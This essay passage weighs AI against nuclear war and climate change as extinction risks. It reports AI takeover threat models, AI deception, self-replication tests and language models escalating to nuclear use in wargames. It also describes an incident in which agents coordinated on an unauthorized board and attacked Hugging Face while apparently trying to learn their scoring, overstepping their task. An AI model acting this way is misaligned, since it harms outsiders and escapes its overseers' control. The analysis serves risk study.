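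If all four requirements are necessary, preventing any one of them is enough to prevent extinction. Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the chemicals that could overheat the planet, improving surveillance for pandemics and investing in AI safety research. Most of these measures would be worth taking even if AI never became dangerous. He rejects halting AI development because people greatly value its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain.

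### Taking control before killing

The Existential Risk Observatory replied a month later in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). It objected that RAND had calculated whether each method could kill everyone directly, although those who seize power seldom kill everyone they want to control. They show enough strength to make resistance look pointless, and they can kill people later if they want to.

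The Observatory's example is the bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which by its count killed 1,150 people. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, then surrendered to Germany. That is about one death for every 7,800 inhabitants. At the same ratio, roughly 1.1 million deaths would make the whole world surrender. An AI might need even fewer, the Observatory argues, if it could manipulate people's beliefs through the media so that they did not resist, or hack banks and hire people to do its work. Once in control, it could bring about extinction "by any means and over any timespan".

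RAND's four requirements are hardest to meet for an AI that tries to kill everyone while humans are still in charge. An AI that already governed the world would control the key physical systems and would no longer have to hide. It could make people run its power stations until machines could replace them, which would help with the fourth requirement. Only the requirement that it have the objective of killing everyone would be as hard to meet as before.

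One reader commented on *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that the reply "moves the goalpost". The reader argued that RAND had deliberately studied techniques that might cause extinction, and that losing control would not make it any easier to wipe out humanity with nuclear weapons. A response in the same comments was that whoever controls a population can do what they want with it, such as ordering one part to kill another, and that an AI would have billions of years to do so. The reader is right that a takeover would not make a warhead any deadlier, but control would give an AI time, labor and access to other methods. RAND's findings therefore cannot settle how likely extinction would be after a takeover, which Greenblatt estimated at 25%.

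The Rotterdam example supports a weaker conclusion than the one the Observatory draws. When the bombs fell, the German army had been invading for four days and had overrun much of the country. More than 2,000 Dutch soldiers died in the fighting, and the Germans threatened to bomb other cities. The ratio of 0.013% leaves out the army that made the threat believable. An AI would need a comparable force, or something that frightened governments as much. Nor could anyone surrender on behalf of all humanity the way a Dutch commander could order his troops to lay down their arms.

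The occupation that followed the surrender is better evidence of what control makes possible. The Germans and their collaborators murdered about three-quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands, whom no air raid could have singled out. Most other people in the country survived. Control made mass murder much easier, but who died depended on the aims of those in control. The occupation ended after five years because countries that Germany had not conquered defeated it. An AI that had taken over the whole world would face no such countries, so in this respect the example understates the danger of a takeover.

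The Observatory shows that an AI could gain power over organized societies without first killing most of their members, and that RAND's study does not cover what would happen next. To argue that extinction would follow, the Observatory has to assume that the takeover succeeds, that the AI wants everyone dead or lets them die, and that its control eventually extends to every person alive. The last assumption is the hardest to support with historical examples. Occupiers rule people who have addresses, jobs and ration cards, but the survival of the species would depend on people who had left all that behind, and an AI would not learn where they were from a government's surrender.

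### Routes that nobody has described

The Observatory's other main objection is that RAND tested only three routes. It sees no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to these, and says the researchers in effect tried to predict the plans of something vastly smarter than they are. This is a real gap, because Vermeer states the team's view as a claim about any tools an AI might have, and examining three cannot establish that. Soares makes a similar point to Scripps News, saying he worries about an AI that "can start from almost nothing" and end up with its own nuclear weapons or more advanced technology, not about one that takes humanity's weapons.

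Skeptics reply that this makes the danger impossible to test. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable so that they do not become like religious arguments. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, called appeals to an unfathomable superintelligence "handwaving" and wants policy to rest on a chain of physical evidence. More recently, Vermeer was quoted in the Los Angeles Times column as saying that predictions of extinction are "better understood as prophecies", because every one involves critical assumptions that nobody can test.

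The Observatory partly concedes this. In its reply, it calls its own account of a takeover speculative and says that number crunching would do little to prove or disprove it. But nobody can test a claim about methods that haven't been invented, whether it is a reassurance or a warning. RAND's evidence is strongest for an AI that relies on known weapons and depends on human workers. It weakens as the AI becomes more capable, and people who fear extinction mostly worry about an AI far more capable than any that exists.

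## Today's AI, future AI, and the case for putting nuclear war and climate change first

Some researchers rank AI below nuclear war and climate change because an AI that could cause human extinction does not exist yet, while nuclear warheads do and warming is already measurable. They may still think an AI catastrophe is possible, but they think governments should spend their limited money and attention first on the dangers that are already here.

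Etzioni's September 2026 comparison with an escaped virus is an example. Dangerous viruses already exist in laboratories, and one could escape without any new invention. In the article that quoted him, Broad and Metz write that companies can still shut off AI systems that go wrong, although some experts worry that future systems will resist. James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told them that people "tolerate risks that we're used to but fear the new ones". This tendency could lead people to exaggerate the danger from AI, but it could equally make them too relaxed about nuclear weapons, which they have lived with since 1945.

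### Speculative risks

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor develop the argument further in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call a risk speculative if nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and further research could settle the question. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course to hit or not, and further measurements showed which. By contrast, an estimate of a 10% chance of nuclear war in the next decade mostly reflects how unpredictable events are. More observation is unlikely to change that, so they do not count nuclear war as speculative. They consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss.

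But this classification applies to nuclear war, not to extinction through nuclear war. Nuclear war is clearly possible. Whether it could kill everyone depends largely on soot, crops and the weather, and scientists who study these may find that it could not. Extinction through nuclear war is therefore also a speculative risk by Narayanan and Kapoor's definition. Their distinction is a good reason to worry about nuclear war as a disaster, but it does not show that nuclear war is the greater extinction risk.

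*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, objects to classing some risks as speculative and then giving them low priority. It also objects to the idea that people should not prepare for risks that are not immediate enough. The asteroid example supports the first objection, since astronomers kept measuring YR4 even though the risk might have been zero. The second objection depends on how long it takes to prepare. If a danger is ten years away and the defenses take fifteen years to build, waiting until the danger is immediate would be too late.

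Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a takeover is unlikely. They distinguish an AI's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its environment. They expect capability to keep rising indefinitely but think people can prevent AI systems from gaining enough power to be catastrophic. Organizations normally let a system make important decisions only after it has done well at less important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a store as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory.

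This would not catch a system that behaved well until it had enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deceptive behavior, but regard deception as an engineering problem. They point out that better AI also helps people detect deception, and that developers can examine the inside of a system as well as its behavior. Soares's argument that an AI can behave well in training and still have bad motives is weaker if such examinations work, because developers would then have evidence that does not depend on the AI's behavior.

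The essay explicitly excludes military AI, which involves classified capabilities and, according to the essay, needs deeper analysis. This is a serious omission in a comparison with nuclear war, because the two dangers are most likely to overlap in military systems.

In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan qualified another part of their argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They expect AI to change the economy slowly because companies need time to build products and reorganize their work, but they note that attackers don't have to wait for this. They concede that AI might upset the balance between attack and defense in computer security, and that schools, hospitals and power grids would be at real risk. They are discussing human attackers, but the same reasoning applies to an AI that takes over computers without permission.

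Their answer is resilience, meaning defenses spread across society that work wherever an attack comes from. This makes the dispute over priorities less stark than it sounds, because better protection for power grids, for example, would help against criminals, hostile states and a misaligned AI.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Another argument for putting existing dangers first is that attention is scarce. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) accepts that highly capable AI could pose extreme risks, but argues that society should first address more urgent harms, especially because researchers have limited resources. Some critics go further, arguing that talk of extinction makes people care less about harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation.

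Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasized its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes said the discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

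The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* takes this as evidence that the common claim about distraction is false. It is good evidence about what people worry about after reading headlines, but weaker evidence about budgets, because a government cannot spend the same money on two risks. The experiments also compared AI risks with one another, so they do not show whether fear of AI draws attention away from nuclear weapons or the climate.

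### AI as an amplifier of other dangers

AI could also matter mainly by making other dangers worse. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) describes how this could happen without superintelligence. The paper follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining a *risk factor* as something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or makes people less able to respond to one. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might not threaten humanity's future by itself but could lead to the use of nuclear weapons or the development of worse ones.

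Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen suggest that competition over AI could have similar effects. Countries that fear falling behind might cooperate less, neglect safety and invest in autonomous weapons, leaving fewer resources for other problems. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen present these as plausible causal routes and do not estimate how much any of them adds to the risk. They also set aside most of the ways AI could help people deal with existential risks, so they do not claim that AI is harmful overall.

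Amplification could cause an enormous number of deaths but add very little to the risk of extinction, unless AI also made the war harder to survive. If AI doubled the chance of threat A from the earlier invented example, A's extinction risk would rise only from 0.02% to 0.04%, still less than a tenth of threat B's. But if A killed half of humanity each time it occurred, its expected toll would rise from 10% to 20% of everyone alive.

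Nuclear decision-making is the most direct case. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. AI could still influence those decisions if officials used it to assess a crisis or draw up options.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both players assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each player then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match, without seeing the other's choice. Actions ranged from complete surrender to full strategic nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced an action with a more aggressive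 one to imitate accidents.

Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games. Full strategic nuclear war happened three times, although in two of these GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action and the accident rule raised it to the maximum. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent backed down only 25% of the time.

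Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 far more willing to escalate. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight games with a deadline. Payne cautions that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios they were part of. He calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial" and says that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions.

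A larger study found more restraint. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios written by international relations experts. They varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. They recommended using them in less than 2%.

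Part of the difference comes from counting games rather than choices. Payne's games averaged about 31 choices, counting both players. If every choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, 47% of games would include at least one. The rest of the difference probably comes from the games themselves, in which a model faced an opponent, could lose territory and was playing to win. Jensen and colleagues asked for a single multiple-choice answer, with no opponent.

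Jensen and colleagues also found that the models were inconsistent. All five of a model's answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. An official who asked only once could therefore receive advice that the same model would contradict if asked again. Nuclear options made up 31% of answers when the models were advising North Korea and 10% when they were advising the United States, although some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies. The researchers did not collect answers from human experts, so the study cannot show whether the models are more aggressive than the people they would advise.

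### What current AI agents can do

Neither nuclear study tested whether an AI could act by itself for long, as a takeover would require. The best-known measure of this comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives skilled people a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent, a system that can carry out a series of actions on a computer. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the researchers fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs:

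**chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b × log t))**

Here *t* is the human time, and *a* and *b* are numbers fitted to the agent's results. The agent's *50% time horizon* is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, not how long the AI runs. An agent with a two-hour horizon has about a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a human two hours, and may finish it in minutes.

The horizon has grown quickly. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put it at about 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). METR later corrected its method, which cut the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026 it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about two working days, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks.

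METR's researchers therefore updated the test in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, the updated test includes much longer tasks and some that require judgment. The models kept improving exponentially on tasks whose results a computer can check. In one judgment task, the models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

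An AI would need more specific skills to escape its developer's control. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published RepliBench, which has 20 groups of tasks testing the skills an AI would need to copy itself and keep the copies running. In 15 of the groups, the best model tested succeeded at least once in ten attempts on more than half of the tasks. The models could rent computers and write programs that spread, but had trouble passing identity checks and keeping copies running reliably. The institute concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication. Companies have since replaced those models with more capable ones, so the results on separate skills are now more useful than that conclusion. Doing each step in a test is still much easier than doing all of them in the real world, where a bank or a security team may notice the first mistake.

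### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills, although nobody had ordered the attack. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorized. About 700 of them joined the attack.

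The incident is evidence that large numbers of agents can coordinate without being told to, and that they can harm outsiders while working on a task their developer gave them. It also complicates Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that systems which behave badly will fail early tests, because these agents did fail a test, but the failure harmed another company.

METR found no broader plan behind the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how OpenAI would score their work. That is very different from seeking power over governments, although an AI could in principle do a lot of damage for an equally narrow reason.

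OpenAI contained the agents, and later paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in August. This supports Broad and Metz's remark that companies can still shut off AI systems that go wrong. But the attack took place from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely attackers until 20 July. A company can only shut off a system once it knows something is wrong, which in this case took about a week. These agents were not trying to survive a shutdown, but an AI that was could use a week like that to copy itself elsewhere, if it had the skills RepliBench tested.

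Business Today, summarizing another MIT Technology Review discussion, reports that such incidents have intensified concern even though current systems are still far from being able to cause extinction. One contributor saw no realistic way for AI with present-day capabilities to kill everyone. Another was more cautious because some developments once dismissed as speculative have become more plausible. Both could be right, since the first was talking about present systems and the second about how quickly they change.

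### How far the trend can be extrapolated

People who expect dangerous AI soon usually start from the speed of recent progress. Newsroom America reports that METR's time horizon has been doubling every four months. If that continued, agents would go from tasks that take a person 16 hours to tasks that take a working year of 2,000 hours in seven doublings, or 28 months. At one doubling every seven months, it would take about four years.

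Progress might also speed up if AI systems do more of the research that improves them, a process known as *recursive self-improvement*. METR published a study of this at Anthropic in November 2026. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (TheZvi), METR's central estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the increase. Greenblatt, whose estimates of deaths after a takeover appear above, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

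Skeptics have made similar mistakes. In July 2025 Brookings cited evidence that improvement had recently slowed, but METR's later measurements do not support this. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that events have already disproved these predictions or soon will. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The prediction about persuasion now looks much less safe, though the study does not fully refute it, because Narayanan and Kapoor had already pointed out that people often give to charity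 willingly.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) checked whether the trend is sound by reanalyzing the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The chart therefore overstates some of the early progress. This overstatement matters less for recent models, because outside that range difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of task length.

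ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, looked at errors in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less certain. One plausible kind of error would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 16-hour horizon could really be 7 hours or 37. With a doubling time of four months, that error would shift a forecast by about five months, which is small compared with the disagreement over whether the trend will continue at all.

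A more serious objection is that the test may measure the wrong kind of work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks favor tidy tasks because a computer must be able to score them. He compared forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and found that the systems could complete only much shorter tasks in real research. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than either AI 2027 or an extrapolation of METR's chart predicted.

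Naam's data and METR's study of Anthropic seem to support opposite conclusions, but they come from different companies and measure different things. Naam used hardly any data from Anthropic because Anthropic has not published anything as detailed as OpenAI has. METR had access to Anthropic's internal evidence, but TheZvi reports that Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks from the published version, along with some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. Outsiders therefore cannot check the strongest evidence that progress is accelerating.

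Even if the trend in completing computer tasks continues, defeating governments is a different kind of problem. Developers improve AI at coding and mathematics by letting it try many times and rewarding the answers that pass an automatic check. Newsroom America notes that this is harder when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. An AI could not practice taking over the world thousands of times and learn from the results. Its opponents would also change their behavior after each attempt, whereas a programming task stays the same.

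Reliability would also matter more. If a plan depended on ten steps and the AI had a 50% chance of completing each one, the whole plan would succeed about once in a thousand attempts. An agent working on software can usually retry a failed step easily. An AI fighting a government might be able to retry some steps in secret, but failing even once at others, such as seizing a weapon or a power station, would reveal what it was doing.

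None of this rules out a much more capable AI that plans well and rarely fails. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised models did poorly on open-ended tasks, and that a fuller understanding would take much more work. If AI can speed up research on AI, its poor judgment may not last. But better judgment alone would not be enough. METR's tasks do not test whether an AI could command robots or run its own power supply, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so from computers that people at OpenAI could turn off.

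## Whether nuclear war or climate change would leave survivors

Scientists can partly assess whether a large nuclear war or extreme warming could kill everyone, because they know a good deal about how soot, crops and the human body behave. In a large nuclear war, far more people would probably starve than die in the explosions, many of them in countries where no bomb had fallen.

### From burning cities to famine

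A nuclear explosion over a city gives off enough heat to start fires kilometers away, and the blast starts more. If there is enough to burn, the fires can merge into a firestorm, a single huge fire whose strong column of rising air carries soot upward. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but the stratosphere is above nearly all rain, so soot that gets there can stay for years. Sunlight warms the dark particles, which makes them rise further, and winds spread them around the world. In the resulting *nuclear winter*, less sunlight reaches the ground, temperatures and rainfall drop, and crops fail.

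Forest fires have shown part of this chain on a small scale. Smoke from fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 rose into the stratosphere, circled the globe and stayed up for months. Those fires put at most 20,000 tonnes of soot there, and even the smallest nuclear war that researchers usually model would produce 250 times as much.

ÓhÉigeartaigh takes his famine figures from Xia and colleagues (2022), who fed the output of a climate model into models of crops and fisheries. They simulated six amounts of soot. The first five represent wars between India and Pakistan, and the last represents a war of the United States and its allies against Russia, with attacks on China as well.

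| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons used on cities | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The last column assumes that countries stop trading food, eat all their stored food in the first year, and give people half the grain they now feed to animals. Each country then feeds as many people as it can at 1,911 kilocalories a day and gives everyone else nothing.

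In the worst case, average temperatures over farmland fall by up to 14.8 °C and take more than a decade to recover. Three to four years after the war, the main crops produce about 90% fewer calories than normal. In the second year, the food supply is down by about 99% in the United States, Russia and China, and by 65% in India. Fishing would help little, because wild-caught marine fish provide only about 0.5% of the calories people eat.

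Fewer people would survive if food were shared equally. The world had about 2,855 kilocalories per person per day in 2010, and a 77% fall would leave roughly 650, too little to keep anyone alive for long. The model has survivors because it assumes that some people get enough food and others get none. A real government might try to feed everyone for too long or lose control of the food, and either would leave fewer survivors than the table implies.

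The countries in the study had 6.7 billion people in 2010. If 5.3 billion starved, on top of the 360 million direct deaths, about a billion people would be left. That is 200,000 times the threshold of 5,000 survivors that some forecasters count as extinction.

In *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective*, Tegmark (2015) cites a model in which the same amount of smoke cools much of the world's best farmland by about 20 °C for the first two summers. He concludes that there is no basis for thinking arsenals are small enough "to guarantee the survival of most humans". The later famine figures support this conclusion, but a war that killed most humans could still leave a billion survivors.

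The famine model could be wrong in either direction. It leaves out shortages of fuel and fertilizer, radioactive contamination, killing frosts and the extra ultraviolet light that a damaged ozone layer would let through. It also leaves out most of what people might do to survive, such as planting hardier crops, building greenhouses, or growing mushrooms and seaweed. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* finds that adequate diets from such foods look technically achievable even in an extreme case, if people can increase production quickly and have prepared for such a disaster, which few governments have done.

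### How much soot would rise high enough

All these figures depend on how much soot reaches the stratosphere. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that Reisner and colleagues (2019) expect cities to produce less soot and the fires to spread less of it, which would make the cooling milder. Ross (2025) writes in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that researchers largely agree that a lot of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the whole planet, but disagree about whether that much would get there.

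Ross traces the split to where the scientists work. Those at universities and civilian agencies mostly predict severe cooling, while those at Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, mostly doubt it. He thinks this reflects institutional interests, because severe cooling would make a nuclear first strike self-defeating even if the enemy never fired back. His article appeared in the magazine of the Arms Control Association, which has its own position on nuclear weapons. Such interests are a good reason to check each side's work, but they aren't evidence about how high the smoke from a burning city would rise.

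The US Congress requested the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an independent review. The committee did no modeling of its own, left out radioactive fallout, and did not predict the outcome of any particular war. It found that uncertainty grows with each step from the explosions to the effects on society. Scientists understand the climate fairly well, but know much less about how modern cities burn and how people would react. The committee also said it is still hard to predict whether the fires would send soot into the stratosphere or only into the air just below it. According to Ross, the committee largely avoided saying which studies were more credible. A United Nations panel is due to publish its own assessment in 2027.

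The National Academies review made the largest wars look less likely. Its committee thought a country would probably use about half of its weapons, whereas some earlier studies assumed it would use them all. The committee's large scenario has 2,000 warheads, compared with 4,400 in the worst famine case. If soot rose in proportion to the number of warheads, 2,000 would produce about 68 million tonnes, or less if many of the targets were missile silos and airfields instead of cities. One estimate for a war between the United States and Russia is lower, at 30 million tonnes (90% range 14 to 66 million). In the famine model, 27 to 37 million tonnes of soot would leave 1.4 to 2.1 billion people without food.

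The soot dispute therefore matters much more for the number of deaths than for the risk of extinction. Billions more people would survive if the skeptics are right, but even the worst modeled case leaves about a billion survivors. The main reason the extinction risk could be higher is that the cooling might last much longer than the soot. The National Academies mention that changes in snow and ice could set off long-lasting ice-age conditions, although people with stone tools lived through the last ice age.

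### Islands that could still feed themselves

Some countries would have food to spare even in the worst modeled case. In 2022, Boyd and Wilson, two researchers in New Zealand, took the food that island nations produce and reduced it by the losses from an earlier version of the same famine model. They then looked for islands that would still have at least 2,200 kilocalories per person per day. Of the 38 in the data, five passed with 150 million tonnes of soot:

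| Country | Kilocalories per person per day, normal | In the worst nuclear winter | Extra people it could feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 12,938 | 9,483 | 85 million |
| New Zealand | 9,569 | 4,000 | 4.2 million |
| Iceland | 11,660 | 3,486 | 214,000 |
| Solomon Islands | 3,385 | 2,939 | 231,000 |
| Vanuatu | 3,280 | 3,146 | 132,000 |

These figures come from a preprint, and peer review changed some of them slightly but not the conclusions. The five countries together have about 32 million people, so they could feed roughly 120 million in all. Even if everyone else on Earth died, that would leave more people than Germany has now.

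Four of the five are in the Southern Hemisphere, far from the likely targets, and the ocean around them cools slowly. Australia also benefits from relying on wheat, which in the model grows about as well or better there because it suits cooler weather. Estimates for New Zealand vary. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* gives crop yield losses of 8% to 61%, depending on the war, and warns that grain might not ripen at all in the far south of the country.

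Producing enough food does not guarantee that people get it. Boyd and Wilson found that New Zealand exports enough milk powder to meet about 90% of its people's dietary energy needs even in a severe nuclear winter. But farmers need diesel to produce the milk, factories need electricity to dry it, and someone has to deliver it. New Zealand imports its refined fuel and many of its machine parts. If trade stopped and key equipment broke, the country could fall back to something like eighteenth-century farming. That would be civilizational collapse in one of the places best able to avoid it, but not extinction, since people fed themselves in the eighteenth century. Boyd and Wilson think a nuclear winter is unlikely to cause extinction directly. They worry more that the survivors might never rebuild an industrial civilization.

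*No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research on where people would be safest from nuclear war, volcanic eruptions, pandemics, cyberattacks and other disasters. Nowhere did well against everything. Australia was resilient to the widest range of disasters, but even it would need international trade and cooperation. Isolation keeps out a disease, for example, but also makes it harder to replace a broken generator. Boyd co-wrote the review, and the work on nuclear winter relies on many of the same models as the island study, so the review is not an independent check on that study.

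*Islands as refuges for surviving* describes an older argument by several researchers that refuges are rarely worth preparing, because most catastrophes are either too small for a refuge to matter or too large for it to work. If the island figures are right, nuclear winter would be too small for refuges to matter, because whole countries would survive without having been set up as refuges.

### How hot is too hot

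The most direct way climate change could make a place uninhabitable is heat. A resting person produces about 100 watts of heat and has to get rid of it. When the air is hotter than the skin, sweating is the only way to do this, and sweat evaporates poorly in humid air. The *wet-bulb temperature* reflects both heat and humidity, and is the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth with air blowing over it. At a wet-bulb temperature of about 35 °C, the body can no longer lose heat, and even a healthy person sitting in the shade with plenty of water would die within several hours.

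Weather stations in a few places, including the Persian Gulf and Pakistan, have recorded 35 °C for an hour or two. Sherwood and Huber (2010) calculated how much the world would have to warm for longer spells to become a regular threat:

| Global warming | Where the heat would pass the 35 °C limit |
|---|---|
| About 7 °C | Small areas begin to pass it |
| 11–12 °C | Regions where most people now live |

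The world has warmed by roughly 1.4 °C, and current policies would probably lead to a little under 3 °C by 2100. Heat becomes dangerous well below the theoretical limit for human survival. In laboratory tests by Vecellio and colleagues (2022), young, healthy volunteers doing light activity could no longer keep their body temperature stable at a wet-bulb temperature of about 31 °C in humid air. Older people and farm workers would be at risk at lower temperatures. Large numbers of deaths are therefore more likely at moderate warming, but whole regions wouldn't necessarily empty, because people can rest, use cooled rooms or go underground during the worst hours.

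Reaching 11 or 12 °C would take an extraordinary amount of carbon dioxide. Each doubling of its concentration adds roughly the same amount of warming, known as the climate sensitivity:

**warming = climate sensitivity × log₂(concentration ÷ 280)**

The concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere was 280 parts per million before industry and is about 430 today. ÓhÉigeartaigh gives 2.5 to 4 °C as the likely range for climate sensitivity, which is the warming caused by each doubling of that concentration. Two doublings from the preindustrial level, to 1,120 parts per million, would therefore warm the planet by 5 to 8 °C, and three doublings by 7.5 to 12 °C.

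This formula could miss an abrupt change. ÓhÉigeartaigh mentions a model in which the low clouds that shade parts of the ocean break up when carbon dioxide reaches about 1,300 parts per million, causing 8 °C of extra warming. By the formula, carbon dioxide alone would have caused 5.5 to 9 °C by then, so the total would be about 13.5 to 17 °C. That is well past the point at which most of today's populated regions become too hot. The modelers stress how uncertain this is. If the concentration kept rising by 3 parts per million a year, close to the recent rate, it would take nearly three centuries to reach 1,300.

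Even that would not make the whole planet too hot. High mountains and land near the poles would stay below the limit, which is why Vermeer expected people to move there. About 50 million years ago, the Earth was more than 10 °C warmer than in preindustrial times, and mammals lived on every major landmass, though they had far longer to adapt than people would. A forced migration of billions could be one of the worst events in history, but for the species to survive, only a small fraction of those people would have to reach a cool place and grow food there.

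### Why the oceans would not boil

A *runaway greenhouse effect* is the climate outcome that nobody could escape by moving. Warming would feed on itself until the oceans evaporated, as may have happened on Venus. The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square meter, averaged over its surface, and sends the same amount back to space as heat. Normally, a warmer planet gives off more heat, which stops the warming.

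Warm air also holds more water vapor, which is a greenhouse gas. When the atmosphere is hot and wet enough, the vapor blocks nearly all the heat radiated by the surface, and the heat escaping to space levels off at roughly 280 to 300 watts per square meter. If the Earth absorbed more sunlight than that, it could not radiate the excess, and temperatures would rise until the oceans evaporated.

Carbon dioxide heats the surface without making the Sun brighter. The planet would still absorb about 40 watts per square meter less than the ceiling, so it would settle at a higher temperature. Melting ice, thinner clouds and extra water vapor would shrink that margin by making the Earth absorb more sunlight. In some simplified models without clouds, the margin disappears entirely, but only in a far hotter climate than fossil fuels are thought able to produce. The Sun is slowly brightening and will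 eventually make the Earth uninhabitable for animals, though ÓhÉigeartaigh puts that billions of years away.

### The dispute over "Climate Endgame"

If heat alone cannot kill everyone, climate change could cause extinction only in combination with something else. Kemp and colleagues (2022) argue in *Climate Endgame* that scientists have neglected this possibility, and describe the worst cases as "dangerously unexplored" (quoted in ÓhÉigeartaigh). They worry most that warming could contribute to famine, war and disease at once, and leave societies too weak to cope with the next shock. For example, a drought might cause a food crisis that could bring down a nuclear-armed government. They ask for research on such chains of events but do not estimate how likely extinction is.

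Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie replied in a letter to the same journal that catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated. They argued that extreme cases already get too much attention in climate research, because thousands of studies use scenarios with implausibly high emissions. Kemp and colleagues answered that catastrophic risks are plausible and still neglected.

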